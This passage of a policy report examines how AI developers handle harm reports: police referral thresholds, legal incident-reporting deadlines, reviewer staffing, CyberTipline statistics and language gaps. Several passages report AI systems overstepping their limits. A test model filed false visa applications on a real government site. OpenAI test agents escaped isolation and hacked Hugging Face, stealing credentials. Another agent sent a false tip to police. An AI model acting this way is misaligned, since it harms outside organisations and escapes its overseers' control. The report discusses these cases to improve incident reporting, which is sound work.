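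She also wrote that OpenAI had begun to refine its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which was before the shooting. She didn't say in the letter whether anyone had reviewed cases closed under the old criteria. Whenever an operator lowers a threshold, it should rerun the recent cases that fell just below the old one, which should be few enough for people to read.

Banning the attacker also had a drawback. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. Closing an account stops it from being used to get help with an attack, but the company can then no longer see what the person is planning unless it recognises them when they return. A company that bans someone for violence should therefore consider who else needs to know before it closes the case.

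OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no number of arrests, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the new criteria made. For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of the year. Those reports are mandatory, whereas a violence referral depends on someone's judgement about what might happen.

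In October OpenAI also announced measures that stop short of calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on seriously hurting someone, and the company may pause an account after several such endings. It is also working on alerting parents when it pauses a teenager's account (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026)). These measures may help with users who are angry but not dangerous, though dangerous users may learn to avoid typing things that trigger them.

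### Should the threshold be lower?

The Tumbler Ridge case is the obvious argument for referring more people to the police. A company employee reviewed the attacker's account eight months before eight people died. Few attackers will give a chatbot a complete plan, so a rule that requires one will miss most of them. The police can also check things that a company can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or whether a neighbour has already complained. With that information, a local officer might be alarmed by a conversation that a company reviewer finds ambiguous.

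British Columbia relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist, to argue that OpenAI had a duty to warn. No court has yet extended that duty to an AI company. The province also argues that OpenAI publicly committed to detecting and referring threats, then did so carelessly. If that argument succeeds, a company could be worse off for having promised to help, and lawyers might advise other companies to promise less.

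However, people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else, and most violent talk doesn't lead to violence. Novelists work out murder plots, and people who have just lost a custody case say terrible things about their former partners. A lower threshold for referral would send more of these conversations to the police, sometimes in countries where the police themselves are dangerous.

One of the two cases OpenAI cites as a success shows how a referral can affect a suspect. A Brazilian farmer allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to a news report that Rijo summarises, OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. He may well have been dangerous. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI handed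 over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators couldn't see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or he was playing along with a story. A referral should include both sides of the conversation.

The third objection is that users may stop talking. Someone frightened by their own thoughts might say nothing, or switch to a downloaded model that nobody monitors and that may not suggest a crisis line. OpenAI hasn't published any estimate of how many people would do this, and the number would be hard to measure because those people leave.

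Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that 10,000 conversations reach in-depth review in a quarter and that 20 of the users will attack someone. A narrow rule refers 200 people, including 10 of the 20, while a wider rule refers 2,000, including 15 of the 20.

| | Narrow rule | Wider rule |
|---|---|---|
| People referred | 200 | 2,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 10 | 15 |
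| Other people referred | 190 | 1,985 |
| Share of referrals that are right | 5% | 0.75% |

The wider rule finds five more attackers and refers 1,795 more people who would have hurt nobody, or 359 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept that to prevent a school shooting if a referral usually led to a polite visit from a trained officer, but far fewer would if it often led to weeks in a cell. The police would also have to find 15 attackers among 2,000 names, and officers have already had trouble telling which CyberTipline reports matter.

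The right threshold therefore depends on what the receiving police force does with a referral. This varies between countries, and the company can find out some of it. OpenAI's new contact point in Canada could help if information also flows back through it. A developer could use a lower threshold where a specialist threat-assessment team receives the case, and a higher one where only an ordinary police station can. It could also ask the police for the outcome of every referral and publish the totals. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including these figures.

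Reports from other people could improve decisions about escalation without lowering the threshold for it. OpenAI's published process starts with its own software. For example, a woman might report that her brother has bought a gun and talks to ChatGPT about his old school. Her report may supply information that the conversation lacks, and a reviewer can then read the two together.

### Legal recipients and deadlines

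Police referrals by AI companies are mostly voluntary. Other rules set deadlines, but they cover very different events and start their clocks at different moments. The main ones that a pipeline may meet are:

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Route for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services |
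| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 72 hours | New state office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Separate complaint to the national authority |
| US Take It Down Act | A valid request to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made | 48 hours | Request to the platform |
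| India's IT Rules, as amended in February 2026 | A complaint about an intimate or impersonating image, or an official order to remove unlawful content | 2 hours for the complaint, 3 for the order | Complaint to the platform |
| White House process (October 2026) | An incident involving a developer's model | "Immediately" | None announced |

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a public hotline, but only for critical safety incidents. These include death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a "catastrophic" risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly increases such a risk. Catastrophic means, roughly, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage, from one incident. Members of the public rarely witness critical safety incidents. Allan Brooks's report would not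 have qualified, nor would a report of a single suicide that a chatbot had encouraged.

**New York.** The state's RAISE Act will have a similar public mechanism. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a report must give the date, a short plain description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public can hardly know the last of these. Sources differ on when the 72-hour reporting period starts. Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* counts from discovery, apparently following the text before lawmakers amended it. The governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), refers to the developer's determination that an incident has occurred. The second version would give a company that investigates slowly more time, but counting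 from discovery is safer.

New York's attorney general has also opened a confidential portal and encourages AI workers to use it to report unsafe conduct (Laguerre, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*, 2026). Illinois has passed its own frontier AI law that includes incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so a developer may have to report the same event to three states.

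Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, and mostly doesn't cover ordinary chatbots. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, until as late as December 2027 for many systems, so providers have to check which date applies to their product. Under Article 73, a provider can file an incomplete first report and add to it later. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes of the incident. A developer that releases a fix quickly should therefore keep an unaltered copy of the old version.

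The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies suggests deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

**Intimate images.** The Take It Down Act requires platforms that mainly host user content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement that the person didn't consent, and contact details. An image generator that doesn't host users' posts probably isn't covered. If a victim reports a fake to the company whose model made it, the company should immediately explain that the legal request has to go to the site showing the image. Better still, the company's form could collect the required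 details and produce the request for the victim to sign.

India's two-hour limit leaves little time for complaints to wait in a queue. If complaints arrive at random times and staff check for them every four hours, half will already be late when someone first sees them. The escalation table applies the two-hour limit everywhere because it is easier to run one procedure than to first find out where each victim lives.

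**The White House.** In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website after a practice version failed to load. The department processed none of them. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then told developers that they must disclose such incidents and remedy any harm, as reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force's statement called this a national security obligation but named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

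Days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design the process (Hoefer). The task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent. That would encourage frank reports, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Until the process has a published form and a deadline, a developer can only choose a contact in advance and keep a record of what it sends.

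Several of these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of something, and a user's message may make it aware. A pipeline should record when each report arrived, when a person first read it and when someone decided that it met a legal definition. Reviewers can use a short list of triggers, such as a death, a break-in or an intimate image, to decide when to send a copy of the case to a lawyer, without needing to know the laws themselves. The other work continues in the meantime.

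### What the thresholds miss

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate. About 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

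California officials said that the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Under the law, a developer's loss of control over its agents counts only if the agents kill or injure someone, and these agents stole passwords. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

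OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. GovAI's brief recommends that reporting duties cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, better ways to trace an agent to its owner, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early.

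A duty to report every near miss could flood regulators, as broad duties have done elsewhere. The Hugging Face case suggests a narrower duty to report when an AI system enters a computer that its developer has no permission to use, or changes or takes anything on it, even if nobody is hurt. That would have covered the breach, but it might not cover the visa applications, because the form was open to the public. The duty would therefore also need to include false submissions to outside organisations.

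Size thresholds also leave smaller models outside reporting rules. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's law for defining frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June that AI models anyone can download could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one computer to the next. Because developers can't observe such models in use, Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to everyone in the supply chain, including businesses that deploy agents.

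A deadline of 72 hours or 15 days doesn't help while the developer doesn't know anything has happened. Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and OpenAI learned about its own agents from Hugging Face's announcement. A company that suspects an AI agent has attacked it needs a phone number for each large developer, and whoever answers must be able to stop an agent before anyone knows whose it is.

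## Staffing, backlogs and surges

A team can meet the time limits in an escalation table only if enough people are on duty. The number of people needed on an average day is easy to work out, but surges are harder to plan for.

### How many reviewers are enough

Suppose a developer receives 20,000 reports a day, which group into 5,000 cases, and each case takes 4 minutes to review. That is 333 hours of work a day. After breaks, meetings and training, a reviewer has about 6 productive hours in a shift, so 56 reviewers can just keep up. A team of 70 can finish 6,300 cases a day, which leaves a margin of 1,300. Reports also arrive at weekends, so if everyone works five days in seven, keeping 70 reviewers on duty each day requires 98 people on the payroll, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

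Now suppose that volume triples for two days, perhaps because newspapers have covered a death linked to the chatbot.

| Reviewers on duty | Cases finished per day | Backlog after two days | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 5,040 | 19,920 | 498 |
| 70 | 6,300 | 17,400 | 13 |
| 84 | 7,560 | 14,880 | 6 |

The three backlogs are fairly similar, but the recovery times differ because a team can catch up only with the capacity it has left after handling new reports. The team of 56 would face another surge long before it recovered from this one.

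*Little's law* connects the length of a queue to the wait. Over a long period in which the queue neither grows nor shrinks overall:

L = λ × W

Here *L* is the average number of cases waiting, λ is the number that arrive each day, and *W* is the average wait in days. If 10,000 cases are usually waiting and 5,000 arrive each day, the average wait is two days. Reading urgent cases first doesn't change this average, unless they take more or less time to handle than other cases. It shortens the wait for urgent cases and lengthens it for those where a delay does less harm.

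At the peak of the backlog, 70 reviewers taking cases in order of arrival would reach the newest one after 2.8 days. A good ranking rule lets a report about a suicide planned for that night skip the queue. But an urgent report the classifier misses will wait in the backlog, so surges make the classifier's mistakes more dangerous.

### Why specialists fall behind first

A large team copes well with ordinary random variation, because when one reviewer is busy, the next case goes to someone else. A lone specialist has nobody to pass it to. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula gives the average wait before the specialist starts on a case:

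wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here *s* is the average handling time and ρ is the share of working time the specialist spends on cases. With 30 minutes per case, the waits are:

| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 9.5 hours |
| 99% | 49.5 hours |

The escalation table gives an image-abuse specialist two hours to open a case. About 36% of cases will wait longer than that if the specialist is busy 80% of the time, compared with about 7% if the specialist is busy half the time. A short time limit therefore requires some idle time, though a manager may see it as a waste of money.

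If two specialists who are each busy 80% of the time share one queue instead of working from separate ones, the average wait drops from 120 minutes to 53. Small developers and charities could get the same benefit by sharing specialists, if their privacy rules permit it. These waits are in working hours, so a case that arrives on Friday evening may wait until Monday unless someone is on call.

### How bundling changed the CyberTipline

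The CyberTipline has had surges too large to cover by hiring. One viral meme brought it a million reports in a day, according to The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024). The daily average for 2023 was about a tenth of that. At 4 minutes each, reading them all that day would have taken more than 11,000 people. NCMEC took weeks to get through the backlog, which it did by making copies of the same image easier to cluster.

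In 2024, NCMEC began letting large platforms bundle reports about one viral event into a single report or a small set. A bundle still lists every user and incident, as NCMEC (2025) explains. The annual total fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. When NCMEC undid the bundling, it counted 29.2 million incidents in 2024, the NZ Herald reports, so bundling explains about 8.7 million of the fall. The other 7 million were incidents that platforms no longer reported. NCMEC blames some platforms' poor reporting and the spread of end-to-end encryption, and doesn't think abuse has declined.

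Anyone who saw only the totals could have concluded that abuse had almost halved. An operator that introduces grouping should publish both the number of reports and the number of cases, and recalculate at least one earlier year using the new method.

In 2025 the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports, or about 58,000 a day. Five companies sent more than three quarters of them. Only about 5,700 came directly from victims, roughly one in 3,700, so a surge of reports caused by a software change at one large company could easily bury them. Victims' reports need their own queue, with reviewers who don't get reassigned when a company sends a large batch.

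NCMEC saves much of its reviewers' time by recognising files they have already labelled. Fewer than half of the images that companies submitted in 2025 were unique, and only 28% of the videos were. Developers can expect to save less time, since few chatbot failures are exact copies of earlier ones.

Spare reviewers help with a short surge but not with lasting growth. INHOPE, the international network of hotlines, processed nearly 4.8 million reports of suspected CSAM in 2025, 450% more than the year before, according to HEJNU. A hotline that had planned for tripled volume over two days would have had to redesign its whole process to handle that growth.

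### A million reports with nothing to act on

NCMEC's figures for AI-related reports rose even faster, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's scan of AI training data and contained nothing the police could act on. None of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated images (Techdirt, *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*). They counted as AI-related because Amazon had collected the files to train AI. Amazon later withdrew almost all of its reports as false alarms.

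The current version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives a total of just over 400,000 AI-related reports for 2025. This is about a sixfold rise in a year, compared with the 22-fold rise in the original figures. Even in the corrected total, about half of the reports don't explain how anyone used AI.

Amazon says it warned NCMEC when it set up the channel in 2024 that it wouldn't have enough information to make its reports useful (Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*), so both organisations had reason to expect problems. Checking a random sample before sending the reports would have taken little effort. Only 0.4% of the reports were genuine, so a sample of 100 had a two-in-three chance of containing no genuine CSAM, and finding only one or two genuine files would have been almost as clear a warning. Operators should require such a sample from anyone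 who wants to submit reports in bulk, and agree on the minimum fields before opening the channel.

Shaming a company for submitting many bad reports can discourage careful screening. A letter to NCMEC published by Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, objected that the figures made Amazon's AI products look unusually likely to produce CSAM, when the company had been trying to keep such material out of its models.

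Companies also leave much of the labelling of AI-generated files to NCMEC. Since October 2023, the CyberTipline's form has had an option to mark a file as AI-generated. By the end of 2025, companies had marked just over 11,000 files, while NCMEC's staff had labelled more than 158,000.

### The people who read the chats

OpenAI says on its help pages that automated systems and "a trained team of experts" review users' reports about ChatGPT. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

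OpenAI's estimate implies that about 560,000 users a week show possible signs of mania or psychosis. Spending 4 minutes on one conversation from each would take about 1,240 reviewers with 30 productive hours a week. No company needs to read all of these conversations, but a tiny team can read only a small fraction, and how the software selects that fraction matters more than the readers' skill. OpenAI can hire readers when it wants to, as Cox's report on its chat-rating contractors showed.

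Reading such material can also harm people. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that workers who labelled toxic text for ChatGPT's safety filters read 150 to 250 disturbing passages a day, and that some described the work as torture. Their employer reportedly offered counselling, but the effects lasted, according to Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health*. A team leader in Nairobi told TheWrap that his group labelled sexually explicit text, including descriptions of child rape, nine hours a day, five days a week. More recently, twelve current and former xAI workers said they regularly came across sexually explicit material, some of it AI-generated child sexual abuse material (Futurism's *Grok's Populi*).

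These accounts come from people who chose to talk to journalists, so they can't show what share of reviewers suffer lasting harm. Most of these workers were labelling training data or improving a model, not answering reports. But a reporting pipeline concentrates the worst material, and in the staffing example each reviewer handles 90 cases a day.

A limit on daily exposure to disturbing material raises the number of trained reviewers an operator needs. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 daily cases contain such material and take 8 minutes each. Twelve reviewers could handle them if they did nothing else all day. If nobody may spend more than two hours a day on these cases, the operator needs 34. Each reviewer then sees much less of the material, although more people see some of it. That seems better, but there is no test of it in these accounts. The limit also has to hold during a surge, when managers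 will be most tempted to suspend it and tired reviewers will be least able to judge how they are coping.

### Reports that machines write

The curl project, which makes a tool for transferring data over the internet, used to pay for reports of security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained that poor AI-written reports were hurting and exhausting his team. The reports looked plausible, so somebody had to check each one.

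The curl team tried several remedies before it ended its bug bounty, as LWN recounts. It asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning senders achieved little, because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming had some effect but not enough. Senders labelled every report critical, so their ratings were useless for ranking. In January 2026, curl ended the bounty. It then moved reports to GitHub, with no reward (TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*).

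Rejecting everything written by a machine would also discard good reports. Tsai notes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Since about March 2026, Stenberg has described the situation as "high quality chaos". A filter for bad reports doesn't help much when most of the reports are good and there are too many of them.

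Operators of AI reporting pipelines should ask for evidence they can check, whether a person or an AI wrote the report. Anyone can fake a conversation in which a chatbot recommends poison, but the chatbot's developer can check the conversation against its own records. Charities and people who run public databases could ask the developer to confirm that a conversation exists, without asking for its contents.

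AI agents sometimes send reports that no person intended to send. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, which went to a website about unsolved murders and was marked as spam. The spam label prevented wasted police work, but the same filter could discard a genuine warning from an AI agent. Automated senders should have a separate entry point that requires the name and telephone number of a responsible person. Genuine reports from agents would then be easier to trust, and the operator would know whom to call about a false one.

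### When repairs are the bottleneck

The slowest stage of a reporting pipeline limits how fast problems get fixed, and that stage may come after review. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find security flaws in other people's software and keeps a public ledger of them. In November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4% of the total had a recorded fix. That gap is very large, though some reports may have been too recent for anyone to have acted on them, and the ledger may miss some repairs.

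The same thing can happen inside an AI developer. Suppose reviewers confirm 100 flaws a week and engineers can fix 20. After ten weeks, 800 confirmed flaws are waiting. If the developer hires more reviewers and they confirm 150 a week, 1,300 are waiting after the same ten weeks, and users are no safer. The reviewers' figures would still improve, because they would be closing more cases.

One round of training may fix dozens of related failures in a model, whereas software maintainers often have to patch flaws one by one. But users may wait weeks for the next version, which may have new problems. Staff should keep any temporary blocks and warnings they added during escalation until that version is released.

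The repair queue also needs its own ranking. Reviewers should decide what to read first mainly by whether someone is in danger now, but engineers deciding what to fix first should give more weight to how many people will encounter the same failure before the next release. A reporter's status page should distinguish "confirmed" from "fixed", or people will assume the chatbot is safe again when a reviewer has only confirmed the problem.

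### What each remedy gives up

The next table applies six remedies to the two-day surge, with 70 reviewers on duty. The assumptions in the first column are invented, and each remedy stays in place until the backlog is gone.

| Measure | Backlog after two days | Days to clear it | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17,400 | 13 | Long waits |
| Grouping merges half of the extra cases | 7,400 | 6 | A different, serious failure may disappear into a large case |
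| Automated replies settle a fifth of cases | 11,400 | 5 | Some people get the wrong answer and don't write again |
| AI summaries cut reading time from 4 minutes to 3 | 13,200 | 4 | Reviewers miss whatever the summary omits |
| Reviewers skip a random half of low-priority cases, which are 60% of the total | 8,400 | 3 | Nobody reads the skipped cases |
| 40 trained people join the team | 10,200 | 2 | Cost, and more people exposed to disturbing material |
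| The form accepts only urgent reports | None | 0 | The operator never learns about the rest |

Grouping should come first, because many surges consist of reports of the same problem, and grouping preserves the original reports. With both grouping and AI summaries, the backlog would be 3,200 cases, which the team could clear in less than a day. But grouping does little when a surge consists of thousands of unrelated problems, as may happen after a new model is released.

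Extra staff work well if they already know the job. Brooks's experience with OpenAI's support desk suggests support agents, the obvious people to borrow, need training first. An operator could give a reserve team a day of practice every few months and put it on standby before each major release. Press coverage is harder to predict, but tips about a single event mostly arrive within a few days, so the reserve doesn't have to stay long.

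Skipping low-priority reports at random is fairer than reading until the shift ends and dropping the rest, which would penalise people in certain time zones. It also gives the operator an unbiased estimate of what low-priority reports contain. But reporters deserve to know if nobody will read their message. It is embarrassing for an operator to state on the form that it receives more reports than it can read, but doing so lets people look for help elsewhere.

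Closing the form completely is the worst option for harm reports. The company would lose information, as a software maintainer does when it stops accepting reports of flaws, and a person in danger may lose their only contact with the company. Curl made a more sensible compromise when it stopped paying for reports but continued to accept them. An AI developer could likewise suspend its safety bounty or limit bulk senders during a surge, while still accepting every report of someone in danger.

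### How far to trust AI-assisted review

In the table, saving one minute per case with AI summaries lets the same team finish 8,400 cases a day, but there is little direct evidence on whether such summaries help reviewers of harm reports. The closest published figures are from OpenAI's tests of AI-written safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise danger in sensitive conversations. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality.

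The factuality score is hard to interpret without knowing how the ratings were spread. Most summaries might have contained a trivial error. But if every summary scored either 5 or 1, about one in six would have been badly wrong. A reviewer could tolerate trivial errors but not serious ones. OpenAI also evaluated its own summaries, and it wrote them for a model to use, so the scores don't show whether they would help a person decide faster or better.

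The evidence is better for software that repeats a decision people have already made. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they add its code to the list they share with companies. Software can then recognise copies of the file indefinitely. Similarly, experts could approve an answer to a common problem in AI reports once, and software could suggest it for later cases, with a reviewer confirming that it fits.

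A developer could test AI summaries by giving reviewers a summary for a random half of their cases. A second reviewer would read the full conversations for both halves without seeing the first decision. The trial should measure both time saved and serious problems missed. If summaries caused reviewers to overlook something serious in one case in a thousand, that would be five cases a day in the staffing example. Until such a trial gives good results, reviewers should read the original conversation in any case that might involve death, serious injury or abuse, and use summaries for minor complaints, such as a chatbot insulting football fans.

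## Gaps across languages and regions

The number of reports in each language is a poor guide to where an AI system does the most harm, because the share of harmed users who file reports can differ between languages. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in each of two languages, A and B, and in one year they send 2,000 reports in A and 100 in B. The developer then audits random samples of users in both languages and finds harm to 1 user per 1,000 in A and 3 per 1,000 in B, or 10,000 people in A and 30,000 in B. If every report comes from a different harmed person, 20% of harmed users in A filed a report, compared with 0.33% in B.

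Speakers of B may not know that the channel exists, or may be unable to use it in their language. When they do report, the software may misread the message, or the operator may have no reviewer who understands the case. All four gaps leave the operator with few confirmed cases in B, but each needs a different fix. The next table adds invented figures for each stage.

| Stage | Language A | Language B |
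|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Know the channel exists | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Send a report | 2,000 | 100 |
| Software puts the report in the right queue | 1,900 | 60 |
| Reviewer understands the case | 1,805 | 30 |

Reviewers understand 60 times as many cases in A as in B. An operator that wants to narrow this gap should start at the bottom of the table. If it advertises in B until 10,000 harmed people know about the channel but changes nothing else, it will receive 1,000 reports and understand 300 of them. The number of people who write in and get a wrong answer, or none, will rise from 70 to 700. If it first brings its software and reviewers in B up to the standard of A, it will understand 90 of the 100 reports it already receives, and it can then advertise knowing that it will understand most of the new reports.

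The operator can check for each gap separately:

| Gap | Check |
|---|---|
| People don't know about the channel | Ask a sample of users in each language where they would report a harmful answer |
| People can't use it in their language | Compare how many people open the form and how many finish it, by language |
| Software misreads the report | Have native speakers re-sort a random sample without seeing the software's result |
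| No reviewer understands the case | Have an outside speaker of the language reread closed cases, including those closed as unclear |

Reporting rates also depend on the number of users, which companies sometimes miscount. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports that eight large platforms filed on the EU's common template. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. A developer that overcounted its users in B by the same factor would overestimate the number of people harmed and underestimate the reporting rate.

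### Who writes to a tipline, and in which language

When few reports arrive in a language, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the reporting channel was poorly advertised in that language or fewer people use it. The WhatsApp tipline for India's 2019 election is an example. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the tipline study, gives the languages of the 2,536 different texts that contained checkable claims: 47% were in Hindi, 35% in English, 6% in Malayalam, and about 2% each in Marathi, Telugu and Tamil. PROTO, which ran the tipline, had advertised it most heavily in Hindi and English. The researchers think the shares reflect both the advertising and India's mix of languages.

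Advertising can't easily explain the shares of the smaller languages. Malayalam's share of these texts was roughly twice its share of first-language speakers in India (about 3%), while Telugu's was less than a third of its share of speakers (about 7%).

The software may also have lowered some of the shares. The percentages cover only clusters with at least five different texts, because nobody read the smaller ones. Matching worked badly in Tamil, so the software could easily have split six wordings of one rumour into two clusters of three, and the rumour would then be missing from the figures. Tamil's 2% may be low because few Tamil speakers wrote in, because the software failed to group what they wrote, or both.

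Some users asked the tipline for fact-checks in additional languages. They needed answers that they, or the relatives they wanted to warn, could read. More advertising would not have helped them, because they were already using the tipline.

Two years later, six Indian fact-checking organisations ran tiplines during elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* found only three languages with at least 100 checked text claims: English, Hindi and Telugu. Most voters in the five places would be more at home in Assamese, Malayalam, Tamil or Bengali. The mismatch may have arisen because people anywhere in India could write to the tiplines, and many were asking about COVID-19, which was then at its worst. But the study counts claims that fact-checkers had dealt with, so a Bengali message would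 be missing from the data if the organisation that received it had nobody to check it.

In about two thirds of cases, the tip was out of scope or didn't contain enough information to check. An operator with a similar share should break it down by language, because "not enough information" can also mean that the reviewer didn't understand the tip. Some users also sent tips in more than one language. The language of a message isn't always the one its sender prefers, so it is worth asking which language they want the reply in.

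The lack of a usable form affects many people. According to Janny Leung, whose book on digital multilingualism the *Series Editor's Preface* introduces, most people have a first language that digital services don't support well. Forms for AI reports may add to the problem, because their designers have mostly consulted people like themselves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who commented on FLARE-AI came mainly from North American and European organisations, but note that dozens of countries elsewhere have approved frameworks that the form draws on. This approval gives some reassurance about the form's categories, but it doesn't show that people outside North America and Europe could fill in the form.

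### Where the software misreads people

In the 2021 claim-matching test by Kazemi and colleagues, the F1 scores were 0.88 for English, 0.82 for Hindi, 0.79 for Malayalam, 0.74 for Bengali and 0.57 for Tamil. The exact ranking is uncertain because the test sets were small. The Tamil set had 298 pairs, of which about 33 were real matches.

Some of the trouble came from the human labeling. The researchers asked three native speakers of each language whether messages contained a checkable claim. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.30 among the Bengali speakers and about 0.6 in the other groups. One of the three Tamil speakers then ran out of time, which left two for the matching test. An operator that wants to train software in a small language will have the same difficulty finding enough people to label examples.

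Newer systems do much better, but their scores by language can mislead. In the 2025 competition that Peng and colleagues organised, the winning system found a correct fact-check for every Malay post and 99% of Thai posts, compared with 92% of English ones. The Malay and Thai scores were higher because it is far easier to find the right item in a short list, and the system had to search only 686 fact-checks in Malay and 583 in Thai, compared with more than 145,000 in English. A reporting pipeline that has received only a few hundred Thai reports will have a similarly inflated score for Thai, which may fall as more reports arrive.

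The competing systems generally did worse on Polish and Turkish, which the organisers had left out of the training data. None of the ten languages in the single-language test originated in sub-Saharan Africa, so the results don't show how well the systems would handle Swahili or Hausa. In the cross-language test, Hindi posts paired with English fact-checks made up 44% of the pairs, and most other pairs also included English. The winner's 86% is therefore weak evidence about whether software could match a Bengali report with a Turkish one.

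On the 2019 tipline, 203 of the 257 clusters with checkable claims contained only one language. Some rumours stay within one language, but the software may also have failed to connect a rumour with its translation. When it connected messages in different languages, it was usually right. In their 2021 test, Kazemi and colleagues had a journalist check examples from 137 mixed-language clusters. In 132 of them, the journalist confirmed that the examples made the same claim.

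The wording and language of the software's instructions can also affect the result, which an operator can test in an afternoon. Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, asked six openly available language models whether a fact-check applied to a post, using 16,000 pairs in 20 languages. They gave the instructions in English and then in the language of the post. When the instructions were only a question, one model scored 73 in English and 64 in the posts' languages. When the researchers added a short description of the task, the same model scored 3 points higher with translated instructions than with English ones.

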